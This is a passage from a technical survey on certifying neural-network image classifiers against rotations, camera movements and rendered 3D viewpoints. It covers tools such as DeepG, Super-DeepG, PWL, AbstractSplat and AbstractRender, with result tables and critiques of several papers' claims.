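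They also prove that splitting is unavoidable for verifiers of this type. If one pass certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of them. An equal blend of an upright "1" and the same "1" turned by 90° is a cross, which a sensible classifier need not label as a 1. A single pass over a wide range of angles may therefore fail even if the classifier recognises every rotated digit.

Mohapatra and colleagues considered the step from Hamdi and Ghanem's maps to verification beyond the scope of Hamdi and Ghanem's paper. Their own method, Semantify-NN, doesn't supply that step either, because it needs an explicit function from the original picture to the changed one. A photograph of a teapot's front doesn't show its back, so there is no such function for turning the teapot around.

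### Fitting a line to each pixel

Rotating a picture takes sines, cosines, multiplications and interpolation between pixels. Bounding each operation separately adds some slack every time. Balunović, Baader and colleagues avoided this in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, published in 2019. Their tool, DeepG, treats the whole chain as one function of the angle and encloses it between two straight lines. It finds the lower line in three steps:

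1. Compute the pixel's value at some sampled angles, and find the line that stays below all the samples while lying as close to them as possible on average.
2. Compute a proven limit on how far this line rises above the pixel's true value at any angle in the range.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In the paper's example, one pixel of a handwritten digit changes as the digit rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°). At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last samples but rises above the true curve at some angles between or beyond them. In the second step, DeepG finds an excess of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by their sum, 0.10, to get the final bound of 0.97 − 0.90φ.

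The second step uses the Lipschitz argument again, but now the constant comes from a formula. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels for each degree of rotation. Neighbouring pixel values differ by at most 1, so the value at that point can't change by more than about 0.25 per degree, even if the point moves diagonally. DeepG computes such a bound for each interval of angles and keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound. This calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so it doesn't need the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which made the argument impractical for InceptionV3.

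Since every line is a formula in the same angle, the verifier can also cancel terms across pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

The table shows results for images that the network classified correctly before any change. The random search tried 100 changed versions of each image.

| Change | Certified using plain ranges | Certified by DeepG | Failure found by random search | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
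| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% | 0% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% | 1.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, small scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes together | 0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% | 10.8% | 1.4% |

The last column counts images that DeepG didn't certify and the random search didn't break. There are few of these for CIFAR-10 rotations. For the combined changes, they make up two thirds of the images, so we can infer little from the 34% about how robust the network is.

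The share of images certified depends on training as much as on the bounds. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images for an ordinarily trained network and 77%, the figure in the table, for a network trained on shifted digits and pixel attacks. Part of this gain is real robustness, because the random search found misclassified shifts for 52% of images with the ordinary network and 1% with the other.

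### Tighter shapes or smaller pieces

A single line fits a strongly curved pixel function poorly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces each line with two segments that meet at a corner. The method, PWL, still uses samples and a Lipschitz search to ensure that the bounds are sound. For a convolutional network under rotations of up to 10°, with a 30-minute limit per image, it raised the share of digits certified from 20% to 48%.

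More segments would tighten the bounds further, but the enclosed set has to stay convex, so it always includes blends of the images it contains. Only splitting the range of angles can remove these blends. Batten and colleagues preferred not to split the range because each piece requires another run of a slow verifier.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made splitting cheap. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's three steps but removes the two slow searches. For the first step, they prove that the best line must touch at least one sample. The tool can therefore try each sample in turn, compute the best slope through it with a short formula, and keep the best result. For the last two, it divides the range into N equal parts and measures the gap between the pixel's value and the line at the middle of each. The smallest gap over the whole range is at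 least

smallest measured gap − L × (width of the range) / (2N)

where L limits how fast the gap can change. A negative result is the amount by which the line has to drop. A graphics processor can do this for all the pixels and parts at once.

The table compares the methods on 100 digits rotated by up to 30° either way. The network classifies 98 of them correctly without rotation.

| Method | Size of each piece | Digits certified | Seconds per image |
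|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48 |
| PWL | 6° | 91 | 28 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 0.13 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 211 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

PWL's better shapes add five certified digits. Cutting the pieces from 6° to 1° adds twelve, which certifies every digit that the network recognised. The twelve digits that DeepG missed with 6° pieces were therefore robust. The 526-fold speedup is partly due to hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. PWL's time comes from its own paper.

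Small pieces don't make up for bad bounds, though. FGV, a very fast tool that uses plain ranges, works well on networks trained specially for it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10°, it certified at most 23%, even with ten million pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20.

Super-DeepG also handles a network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, without special training. Of 100 images, the network classified 59 correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 18 for rotations of up to 5°. The number of parts still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

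In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio reduce several parameters to one by running a single curve through the whole parameter space. Their method estimates the Hölder constant during the search, and they acknowledge that it could in theory settle on a local minimum and wrongly classify a network as robust. It therefore gives weaker evidence than the proved pixel bounds of DeepG and its successors.

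### From camera pose to pixels

Rotating a picture in its own plane is not the same as moving the camera. Durand and colleagues extend PWL to real camera movements by using a homography, the rule that links two pictures of the same flat surface. It is a 3 × 3 matrix:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and the position of the image centre. R is the camera's rotation and t is its shift. n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the first camera position. To find where a point (u₀, v₀) ends up, we multiply H by (u₀, v₀, 1) and divide the first two results by the third. The division produces perspective, making distant parts of the surface look smaller. The earlier formulas for rotating, scaling and shearing a picture have no such division, so they can't represent a change of perspective.

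For yaw, when the camera turns left or right by an angle ψ, the formula for tracing a new pixel (u, v) back to its source in the original picture simplifies to

u₀ = x_c + f tan(ψ + α)
v₀ = y_c + (v − y_c) cos α / cos(ψ + α)

where f is the focal length in pixels, (x_c, y_c) is the image centre, and α is the angle between the pixel's line of sight and the camera's axis. The pixel's new value comes from interpolating the original picture at (u₀, v₀).

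The formula fails when ψ + α reaches 90°, because the source point goes to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists. In the experimental setup, this would happen only at turns of 72° or more, well outside the tested ranges. The 72° limit also implies a focal length of about one and a half image widths, so a turn of 5° moves the centre of the image by about 13% of the image width, or nearly four pixels for a digit.

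The Lipschitz constant has to limit how fast the gap between the fitted line and the pixel's value can change. Durand and colleagues add three terms:

- the slope of the fitted line
- the fastest horizontal movement of the source point, times the steepest horizontal change in the picture
- the same product for the vertical direction

For yaw, the source point moves fastest at one end of the range of angles, so the calculation is short. With the focal length above and turns of up to 5°, it moves at most 0.76 pixels per degree at the centre of a digit. The pixel's value therefore changes by at most 0.76 per degree, a kind of proven limit that rasterised images of three-dimensional objects lack.

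If this constant is too small, the resulting proof can be false. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected the PWL code they used, which had left out the slope of the fitted line.

### Flat scenes and turning cameras

When a camera shifts sideways, nearby objects move across the picture faster than distant ones and may hide them. The homography doesn't account for this, so for shifts it holds only for flat or nearly flat scenes, such as road markings, traffic signs and runways, and not for objects like a chair. If the camera only turns on the spot, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so it holds for scenes of any shape.

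Turning the camera on the spot (yaw) differs from changing the azimuth on Hamdi and Ghanem's maps, though. Changing the azimuth moves the camera around the object, which stays centred while new sides come into view. Yaw shifts the object across the frame but shows the same sides. A certificate for 5° of yaw therefore guarantees nothing about 5° of azimuth.

The paper's simplified formulas for shifts assume a level camera above a horizontal surface, such as a road, where moving the camera sideways shears the picture. An upright sign facing the camera would slide across the frame instead, so these formulas suit runways better than traffic signs.

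### Certified shares for a moving camera

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. They varied one movement at a time, with turns of up to 5° and shifts of up to 1 m.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (around the line of sight) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
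| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Shift forwards | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Shift sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical shift | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll and sideways shifts did best on CIFAR-10 and were among the best on MNIST. Under the paper's assumptions, they amount to rotating and shearing the picture, changes that often appear in training.

On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. The network may still be robust on some digits at 10°, because Durand and colleagues bounded each range without splitting it, and they name splitting as the usual remedy for large changes. In Super-DeepG, using smaller pieces raised the count from 86 to 98 digits, which suggests that splitting would help here too, although yaw also pushes part of the digit towards the edge of the frame. Combining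 the homography with a tool as fast as Super-DeepG seems the obvious next step.

Some of the difficulty is an artifact of the experiments. When the camera turns, part of the new picture lies outside the original, and the experiments fill that part with black, whereas a real camera would capture more of the scene. Mirroring the picture at its edge instead raised the certified share from 34% to 42% for yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, but made no difference on GTSRB.

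### Why an uncertified image may still be safe

Durand and colleagues accurately report that the traffic-sign network shows no certified robustness. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the tests reveal "systematic weaknesses" in the networks. A certified share of zero doesn't establish such weaknesses, because an image can go uncertified for several reasons.

One reason a case can lack a proof is that the verifier runs out of time. This happened in 178 GTSRB cases, out of 600 if every image went through all six movements. Most of the cases without a proof lacked one for some other reason. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, the verifier certified 6% of images for yaw and timed out on 50%, so the true robust share could be anywhere from 6% to at least 56%.

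Loose bounds are another. VENUS, the verifier in these experiments, is complete only for the set of images it receives, so its counterexample may be an image that no camera position can produce, like the all-white image in the two-pixel example.

Batten and colleagues' results contain evidence of this. For one small network and a shearing change, VENUS with single-line bounds certified 20% of 50 digits and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two-segment bounds, it certified 26%. If both runs used the same digits, at least three moved from "falsified" to "verified". A sound proof rules out real failures, so the counterexamples for those digits can't have been sheared versions of them.

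The traffic-sign network is also unusual. It is one of the competition's binarised networks, and Durand and colleagues cite earlier competition reports as evidence that these networks lack robustness even to simpler pixel changes. Its zeros may therefore reflect a general weakness, or the difficulty of verifying such networks, as much as sensitivity to camera movement.

Balunović and colleagues tried 100 random transformations per image. Doing the same with camera positions would take little computation and could reveal real failures. The results could then list certified, failed and undecided images separately.

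### A runway classifier

Aviation regulators want this kind of evidence because the usual methods for approving aircraft software don't cover programs that learn from data. Engineers can check ordinary code against its requirements, but nobody writes a network's weights to meet a requirement. Flight tests also can't cover every position of a camera on a landing aircraft, because the positions vary continuously.

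The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what developers of machine-learning systems should demonstrate. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness for several key certification objectives, but it didn't recommend particular tools. The *MLEAP Project* (2023) lists empirical, statistical and formal methods as possible approaches to robustness. Durand and colleagues write that regulated systems "require formal guarantees", which is stronger than EASA's position in these documents.

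Durand and colleagues' case study is a small network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. They trained it on LARD, a dataset of runway images, which they shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. Training included randomly rotated and distorted images but no method aimed at certified robustness. The network classified about 91% of its test images correctly. From a sample of those correctly classified images, they certified 16% for shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

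The paper interprets these figures as limited robustness, but the result for shifts looks too low for real failures alone to explain. By the paper's formulas, if the camera is 100 m above the runway, a 10 cm shift moves no point in the picture by more than about 0.02 pixels. So small a movement seems unlikely to change the answer for most images. Loose bounds or a much lower assumed camera height seem more likely explanations. A 1° sideways turn is a more serious test because it moves the picture by almost a whole pixel if the focal length is again one and a half image widths.

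Either way, a certificate for 10 cm or 1° covers only a tiny part of a landing approach, and a full-size image would be harder to verify. The Airbus and ONERA (French aerospace laboratory) researchers who developed Super-DeepG are also interested in runways. They plan to extend their method from classification to object detection, where the network has to locate the runway as well as recognise it.

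## Bounding the images of a three-dimensional scene

Certifying a map like Hamdi and Ghanem's requires bounds on every image the renderer can produce as the camera moves around an object. A homography gives these bounds for a flat sign but not for a solid object. Researchers have derived such bounds for several kinds of renderer, and in 2025 one group combined them with a classifier and proved the classifier correct over parts of a full circle of views.

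### Interval images of meshes

The first attempts used scenes made of triangles, like Hamdi and Ghanem's. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), looked for regions of camera positions from which all the images are identical. Such regions exist because a rasterised image whose triangles each have a fixed colour changes only in jumps. These jumps rule out a Lipschitz constant, but the image stays the same between them, so one run of the network gives its output for the whole region. They tested the idea on a model of a drone that follows a road. But even a small image has thousands of pixels that can change at different camera positions, so a large area divides into a great many regions.

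A year later, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (2024), Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replaced the identical images of their earlier work with an interval image, which stores the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a region of camera positions. For each triangle in the scene, the method computes the range of depths at which it can appear in each pixel. It then merges the triangles, keeping every colour that could be in front at each pixel. A verifier runs the network on the interval image, and if the proof fails, the method splits the region.

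The method allows the camera to shift but not to rotate. A camera that circles a teapot while keeping it centred in the frame both shifts and rotates, so interval images don't yet give a certified map of azimuth.

### Splats and radiance fields

Later work uses Gaussian splats and neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A Gaussian splat scene consists of many thousands of blurred, coloured ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a colour, an opacity between 0 and 1, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, shape and tilt. The renderer projects the Gaussians onto the image and blends their colours, with the nearest in front. A NeRF, which the *ViewFool* experiments used, stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and opacity at any point in space. Its renderer samples points along each pixel's line of sight and blends their colours in much the same way. Software can fit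 either kind of scene to ordinary photographs, so the bounds can apply to a scan of a real object as well as to a designer's model.

### Abstract rendering step by step

Abstract rendering computes bounds on all the images that a range of cameras can produce. Two 2025 papers from the University of Illinois share the name *Abstract Rendering*. The first, by Li, Ji and colleagues, introduced AbstractSplat, a tool for splat scenes, in March. The second, by Ji, Li and colleagues, presented AbstractRender at NeurIPS later that year. AbstractRender also covers NeRFs and connects the images to neural networks.

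For one pixel of a splat scene, an ordinary renderer does the following:

1. Convert each Gaussian's position and shape from the scene's coordinates to the camera's.
2. Project it onto the image and record its depth.
3. Calculate its effective opacity at this pixel, which falls off with distance from the Gaussian's centre.
4. Blend the colours of all the Gaussians in order of depth.

The abstract version performs the same steps on a whole range of cameras. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, both linear functions of the camera's parameters. CROWN, which bounds ReLUs in this way, also handles the additions, multiplications and exponentials. The third step includes a matrix inversion and the fourth includes a sort, and CROWN's usual tools handle these two operations poorly or not at all.

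The matrix in the third step is the covariance of the flattened Gaussian. The textbook formula for its inverse divides by the determinant, and if the determinant might be close to zero, the range of the result becomes enormous. Li and colleagues avoid most of the division by expanding around a fixed matrix X₀ from the middle of the range. With Δ = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹,

X⁻¹ ≈ X₀⁻¹ (I + Δ + Δ² + … + Δᵏ)

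size of the error ≤ ‖X₀⁻¹‖ × ‖Δ‖^(k+1) / (1 − ‖Δ‖)

Once X₀⁻¹ is known, the first line can be computed with only sums and products. The second line bounds the error from what the first leaves out, so adding this bound to the first line and subtracting it gives sound upper and lower bounds. The expansion works only if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, so AbstractSplat splits the range of cameras until it is.

For a single number x between 0.8 and 1.2, with x₀ = 1, Δ is at most 0.2 in size. With k = 8, the tool's default, the error in 1/x is then less than one millionth. For matrices, the bounds remain somewhat loose because the sums and products have to be bounded too. In the paper's example with a 2 × 2 matrix, the bound is 1.22 wide with the textbook formula and 0.70 wide with the expansion, while random sampling gives a width of 0.66.

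When the order of the Gaussians is uncertain, sorting can put the same Gaussian in two places at once. In an example from Ji and colleagues, two white Gaussians have effective opacities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the first is in front, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the second is in front, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 0.9. But a verifier that has to cover both orders gives the front and back places each an opacity anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. This allows both places to hold the same Gaussian, and the bounds on the brightness run from 0.6 to 1.2, although white has a brightness of only 1.

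AbstractSplat therefore doesn't sort. It compares the Gaussians in pairs:

colour = sum over i of a_i c_i × product over j of (1 − a_j × [d_i > d_j])

Here a is the effective opacity, c the colour and d the depth. The bracket is 1 if Gaussian j is in front of Gaussian i and 0 if not. For any single camera, this formula gives the same colour as sorting, but each Gaussian keeps its own opacity throughout. The comparison also uses the difference between the two depths, which stays fixed if both change by the same amount as the camera moves. The order is then certain, even when the two ranges of depth overlap.

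Li and colleagues test this on a scene with a red, a green and a blue Gaussian, where each coordinate can vary by up to 0.3 in either direction. At one pixel of a 20 by 20 image, the upper bound on the red value is 0.6526 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value they found by sampling is 0.574, so the pairwise bound is almost exact at that pixel.

If two Gaussians actually swap places within the range, the bracket can be 0 or 1, and the bound has to allow for both. Comparing pairs also takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 Gaussians form about 10 billion ordered pairs. AbstractSplat divides the image into small tiles and processes the pairs in batches so that the computation fits in a graphics card's memory.

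A NeRF doesn't need the comparisons, because the points along a line of sight always come in the same order. AbstractRender blends them from back to front, so each opacity enters the calculation at only one step. In an example with five points, this method bounds the pixel's brightness between 0.826 and 0.926, while the usual formula bounds it between 0.780 and 1.029. The brightness in ten thousand random samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

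### How tight the image bounds are

Li and colleagues tried AbstractSplat on six scenes with between 57,000 and 878,000 Gaussians. They measured tightness by the distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour bounds, treating red, green and blue as three coordinates from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results. "Parts" is the number of pieces they divided the camera's range into.

| Scene | Camera movement | Parts | Image size | Time | Mean gap, proved | Mean gap, sampled | Largest gap, proved |
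|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | Shift, 2 m | 10 | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Pine trees | Shift, 10 m | 100 | 72 × 72 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Pine trees | Shift, 10 m | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| Lego bulldozer | Yaw, 0.1 radians | 10 | 80 × 80 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| Lego bulldozer | Yaw, 0.3 radians | 60 | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
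| Garden | Shift, 5 cm | 1 | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| Tree stump | Shift, 2 mm in any direction | 1 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

A gap of 1.73, the square root of 3, is the distance from black to white, so at the worst pixel the bound excludes no colour. Real gaps can be nearly as large. In the bulldozer's 0.3-radian run, sampling alone found a pixel with a gap of 1.67, because a pixel near an edge can change from almost black to almost white.

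The mean gap is more informative about the method. For the garden, it is nearly 14 times the sampled gap after a shift of only 5 cm, though Li and colleagues didn't split that range. Where they did split the range, a verifier could use tighter bounds than those in the table. The 0.64 for the bulldozer describes the combined bounds of all 60 parts, but a verifier can check each part separately, using its own tighter bounds.

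Some of the looseness in the bounds comes from long, thin Gaussians in the scene, whose covariance matrices are nearly singular. In one case the entries of the matrix varied by about 1% or less, yet the bounds on one entry of its inverse ran from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians, and the bounds became visibly tighter. The certificate then covers the retrained scene, which may look slightly different from the original.

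Li and colleagues also compared AbstractSplat with interval images on four views of two scenes that exist as both splats and meshes. By the reported times, AbstractSplat was 1.3 to 17 times as fast. The abstract says the speedup comes "while preserving precision", but the mean gap for interval images was as small or smaller in every test, and less than half as large at the larger shifts. Li and colleagues suggest splitting the range more finely to make up the difference. They also think their approach could cover mesh renderers, which would bring it closer to the original semantic maps, but they didn't test this.

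Besides changes to the camera, both tools can bound the images when part of the scene changes, such as the position or opacity of two trees. For a NeRF of the bulldozer, Ji and colleagues varied the hue of the whole object and got a mean gap of 0.17, compared with 0.14 from sampling. The same method could therefore produce a map with hue on one axis, although they didn't connect these images to a classifier.

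Their abstract also states an over-approximation error of "up to 3%" compared with sampling. A few rows of their results are that close, but others aren't. For the bulldozer's 0.1-radian turn, the proved gap for splats is more than twice the sampled one.

### A circle of certified views

Ji and colleagues then certified a classifier over continuous ranges of camera positions, which the 2019 maps could not do. They moved a camera in a full circle around an object at a fixed distance and height, divided the circle into thousands of parts, and computed bounds on the images in each part. They used CROWN to propagate those bounds through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They certified a part if the lower bound on the correct label's score was above the upper bound on every other label's score.

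The result is one horizontal slice of a semantic map with proved cells. The paper colours the certified views green and all others red, whether the classifier or the proof fails there. Ji and colleagues also report the share of parts in which sampled images were classified correctly. Subtracting the certified share from this gives the share where the proof failed but the classifier was right on the sampled images. The elevations in the table are calculated from the camera's height and its straight-line distance to the object.

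| Object and scene | Elevation | Certified | Failure found by sampling | Neither | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splats | 14° | 74.5% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, splats | 18° | 76.7% | 3.7% | 19.6% | 15 hours |
| Truck, splats | 17° | 31.9% | 28.2% | 39.9% | 16 hours |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 64° | 22.8% | 74.4% | 2.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 7° | 42.1% | 24.1% | 33.8% | 2.0 hours |

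For the car in the splat scene, the certified parts add up to about 276° of azimuth. The car and aeroplane were easiest to certify from the side, and the truck from the front left. None of the objects was certified all the way round. The paper's description of its guarantees as covering a full 360° sweep is true only of the range it examined.

In the two aeroplane rows, the NeRF result is much worse than the splat result, more likely because of the camera angle than the scene representation. The camera looked down at the NeRF aeroplane from 64° and at the splat aeroplane from 14°. Sampling found failures in three quarters of the NeRF parts, so the classifier itself does badly from above, and the proof covers nearly all the remaining parts.

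The truck is the most uncertain case, with 40% of its circle neither proved nor refuted. Bounding the margin directly might reduce that share, since separate bounds on each score may come from different images. Using branch and bound on the ReLUs, as the tools in the verification competition do, might also reduce it.

Neither would fix the main weakness, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge. They bound each pixel independently, which loosens the proof, as in the two-pixel example. This is probably why the parts have to be so small. Each splat circle has 62,832 parts of 0.0001 radians (0.006°). In a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, turning an object by that much moves its surface by less than two thousandths of a pixel. Super-DeepG, which keeps the pixels tied to the angle, certified rotated digits in parts of 1°.

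### Locating and detecting objects

The same bounds work with networks that do more than name an object. Ji and colleagues tested them on GateNet, a network designed to find gates in drone races, after retraining it to estimate the camera's position relative to an aeroplane or truck. A part is certified if the estimate is always within 20% of the true value. They also tested a YOLO2 detector, for which a part is certified if the detector always draws a box with confidence above a set threshold. In both tests the camera moved without rotating.

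| Object and scene | Range, GateNet | Certified | Correct in samples | Range, YOLO2 | Certified | Correct in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splats | 6 m | 23.3% | 52.4% | 6 m | 51.4% | 81.5% |
| Truck, splats | 1 m | 22.2% | 37.6% | 1 m | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 20 m | 37.2% | 46.7% | 3.5 m | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Truck, NeRF | 2 m | 70.0% | 75.1% | 1.5 m | 71.0% | 100.0% |

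GateNet was often wrong even in the samples, so the verifier accounts for only part of its low certified shares. The detector's results are harder to compare because the required confidence was about 0.45 for the splat scenes and 0.12 for the NeRFs. As the paper describes it, the test also doesn't check the box's location, so a confident box around the wrong part of the picture would pass.

### The cost of covering a map

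AbstractSplat's run times give a first estimate of how long it would take to bound the images for a full turn of the camera. Bounding the images of the bulldozer took 138 minutes for 0.3 radians of yaw. If 0.3 radians (17°) is the full width of the range, a complete turn needs 21 such runs and takes about two days. But the paper calls 0.3 a radius, and if the range runs from −0.3 to 0.3, a complete turn takes about one day. Both estimates cover only the bounds on the images, without a classifier. Moving the camera around the bulldozer, instead of only turning it in place, would probably loosen the bounds and require splitting the range into more parts.

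The classifier experiments replace this estimate with measured times for whole circles, at a lower resolution. A two-parameter map needs many circles, so the table extrapolates from two of the measured ones to Hamdi and Ghanem's range of 360° by 100°, assuming square cells and the same time per cell.

| Scene | Width of a cell | One circle | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 0.11° | 94 minutes | 57 days |
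| Aeroplane, splats | 0.006° | 19 hours | 38 years |

These figures are optimistic because a cell that spans elevations as well as azimuths has looser bounds and might have to be smaller. But Ji and colleagues cut the circle into equal parts, and splitting only the cells that fail would take less computation. Each cell can be checked separately, so a hundred graphics cards could finish the NeRF map in under a day.

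Resolution is a bigger obstacle. The classifiers that Hamdi and Ghanem mapped take images of 224 by 224 pixels or more, which have at least 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues found that the time needed to compute the image bounds grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At that rate, the NeRF map would take nearly eight years on one card, not counting the extra work of bounding a network the size of ResNet50.

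### Knowing which cell the camera is in

A robot can rely on a certificate for azimuths from 10° to 20° only if its camera is guaranteed to be in that range. Two papers from 2026 try to provide that guarantee from a single picture of a flat target with a known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, divide the possible camera poses into boxes. For each box, they compute in advance every pixel that the target could cover. When a picture arrives, the method discards any box that couldn't have produced it, then narrows the remaining boxes using the positions of the target's corners. The resulting set of poses must contain the true one.

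In 100 simulated views of a runway number, the final set of poses averaged 0.16% of the volume of all the poses considered, and the calculation took about three seconds. Ladner and colleagues also tested 138 real pictures of a slow-vehicle sign, taken with an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness. The set contained the true pose every time, and averaged 5.5% of the volume for raw pictures and 1.2% after simple noise removal. The guarantee assumes that the whole target is visible, that the camera detects all of the target's edges, and that noise affects at most 1% of the pixels. They based the 1% limit on measurements from the data and did not prove it.

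The second paper gives a weaker result than it claims. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, train a network to estimate the pose and bound its error by

(δ + η)(L_D L_E + 1) + ε

where ε is the largest error on a grid of poses and η is the grid's spacing. L_E is the network's Lipschitz constant and L_D is that of the program that draws the target. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same picture. For the slow-vehicle sign the bound is 434 mm and 22°. For a model of runway markings seen from between 1.2 and 4 m, it is more than 2 m, which is too loose to be of much use.

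The proof uses a constant L_D, set to 1, to limit how much the picture can change as the camera moves. No finite constant can do this, because the pictures contain only black and white pixels and therefore change in jumps. According to the proof, two poses less than 1/L_D apart give pictures that differ by less than one pixel and are therefore identical. If that were true, a series of tiny steps could take the camera anywhere without changing the picture. Checking the bound against 500,000 simulated poses doesn't help either, because those poses came from the same grid that determined ε. The bound may well hold in practice, but the argument doesn't prove it.

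### One reconstructed scene

Every certificate from AbstractRender applies to one reconstructed object in one setting and assumes that the reconstruction is accurate. Ji and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and report how well each scene matches its reference pictures. The typical error works out to 4% to 6% of a pixel's full range for the three objects in the splat circles, and 7% to 9% for the two NeRFs. An error of that size need not change the label, but it is at least ten times the pixel change of 1/255 that already left many of the vision-transformer tasks undecided in the verification competition, so a verifier can't easily account for it as pixel noise in the proof.

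The splat renderer is also simpler than the usual one, because each Gaussian has the same colour from every direction. On a real car, highlights move across the bodywork as the viewer walks round it. These highlights could affect a classifier's output, but the certificates don't account for them.

Measuring the reconstruction's errors may be more practical than proving limits on them. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to bound the colour errors of splat scenes in new views. Combining such a bound with abstract rendering would give a guarantee about the real object at a stated confidence level. The proof would still have to succeed when the images can vary by the size of the bound.

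## Certificates over learned generators and embeddings

Homographies and splat renderers calculate each pixel by a known rule. There is no such rule for how a street looks in snow, how a face looks with a moustache or how a photograph would look as a painting. The usual substitute is a learned generator, like those in the verification competition's dist_shift and cGAN tasks, which turns a short list of numbers, called latent values, into an image. If G is the generator and u the list, a verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network and try to prove that

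m(G(u)) > 0 for every u in U

where m is now the margin on the image G(u). U is usually a box or a line of latent values, and the proof covers only the generator's pictures, which may differ from real ones.

### A proof map of a road

Serrano, Sylla and Warren drew what they call a proof map in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020), a year after the first semantic maps. The proof map's axes are a car's yaw and its distance from a lane marking. The network under test takes a camera picture and estimates that distance, so it outputs a number instead of a label.

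They collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to black and white at 16 by 16 pixels, and trained a generator to draw the picture for any distance and yaw. They then divided the map into 400 cells and used a solver to try to prove, for each cell, that the estimate stays within 25 cm of the distance given to the generator. The solver proved 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at once. The failures were close to the marking at negative yaw and about 3 m from it at positive yaw.

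A counterexample here is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can put the simulated car in that position and check whether the network also fails on the image the simulator renders.

In a second experiment, some of the lane markings had a gap of varying width. Serrano and colleagues let the generator learn the gap as an extra latent value instead of defining a parameter for it. With a different network and a tolerance of 50 cm, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided. They had to limit the capacity of the network that learned the extra value, because otherwise changing that value also changed the view.

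### Learned fog and shear

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used generators that modify an existing picture x. Each generator learns one kind of change, such as fog, and takes x and a latent vector z as input. The certificate covers every image the generator can produce from x when the norm of z is at most δ.

Most image generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Straight-line bounds fit it loosely, so a verifier may find a false counterexample, with a pixel value that the sigmoid can't produce from the given input. Wu and colleagues rule it out by adding a bound made of two straight pieces that meet at the sigmoid's true value at that input, then run the verifier again. This raised the average δ they could certify by about 5% to 13% compared with branch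 and bound without this step.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified within 20 minutes each.

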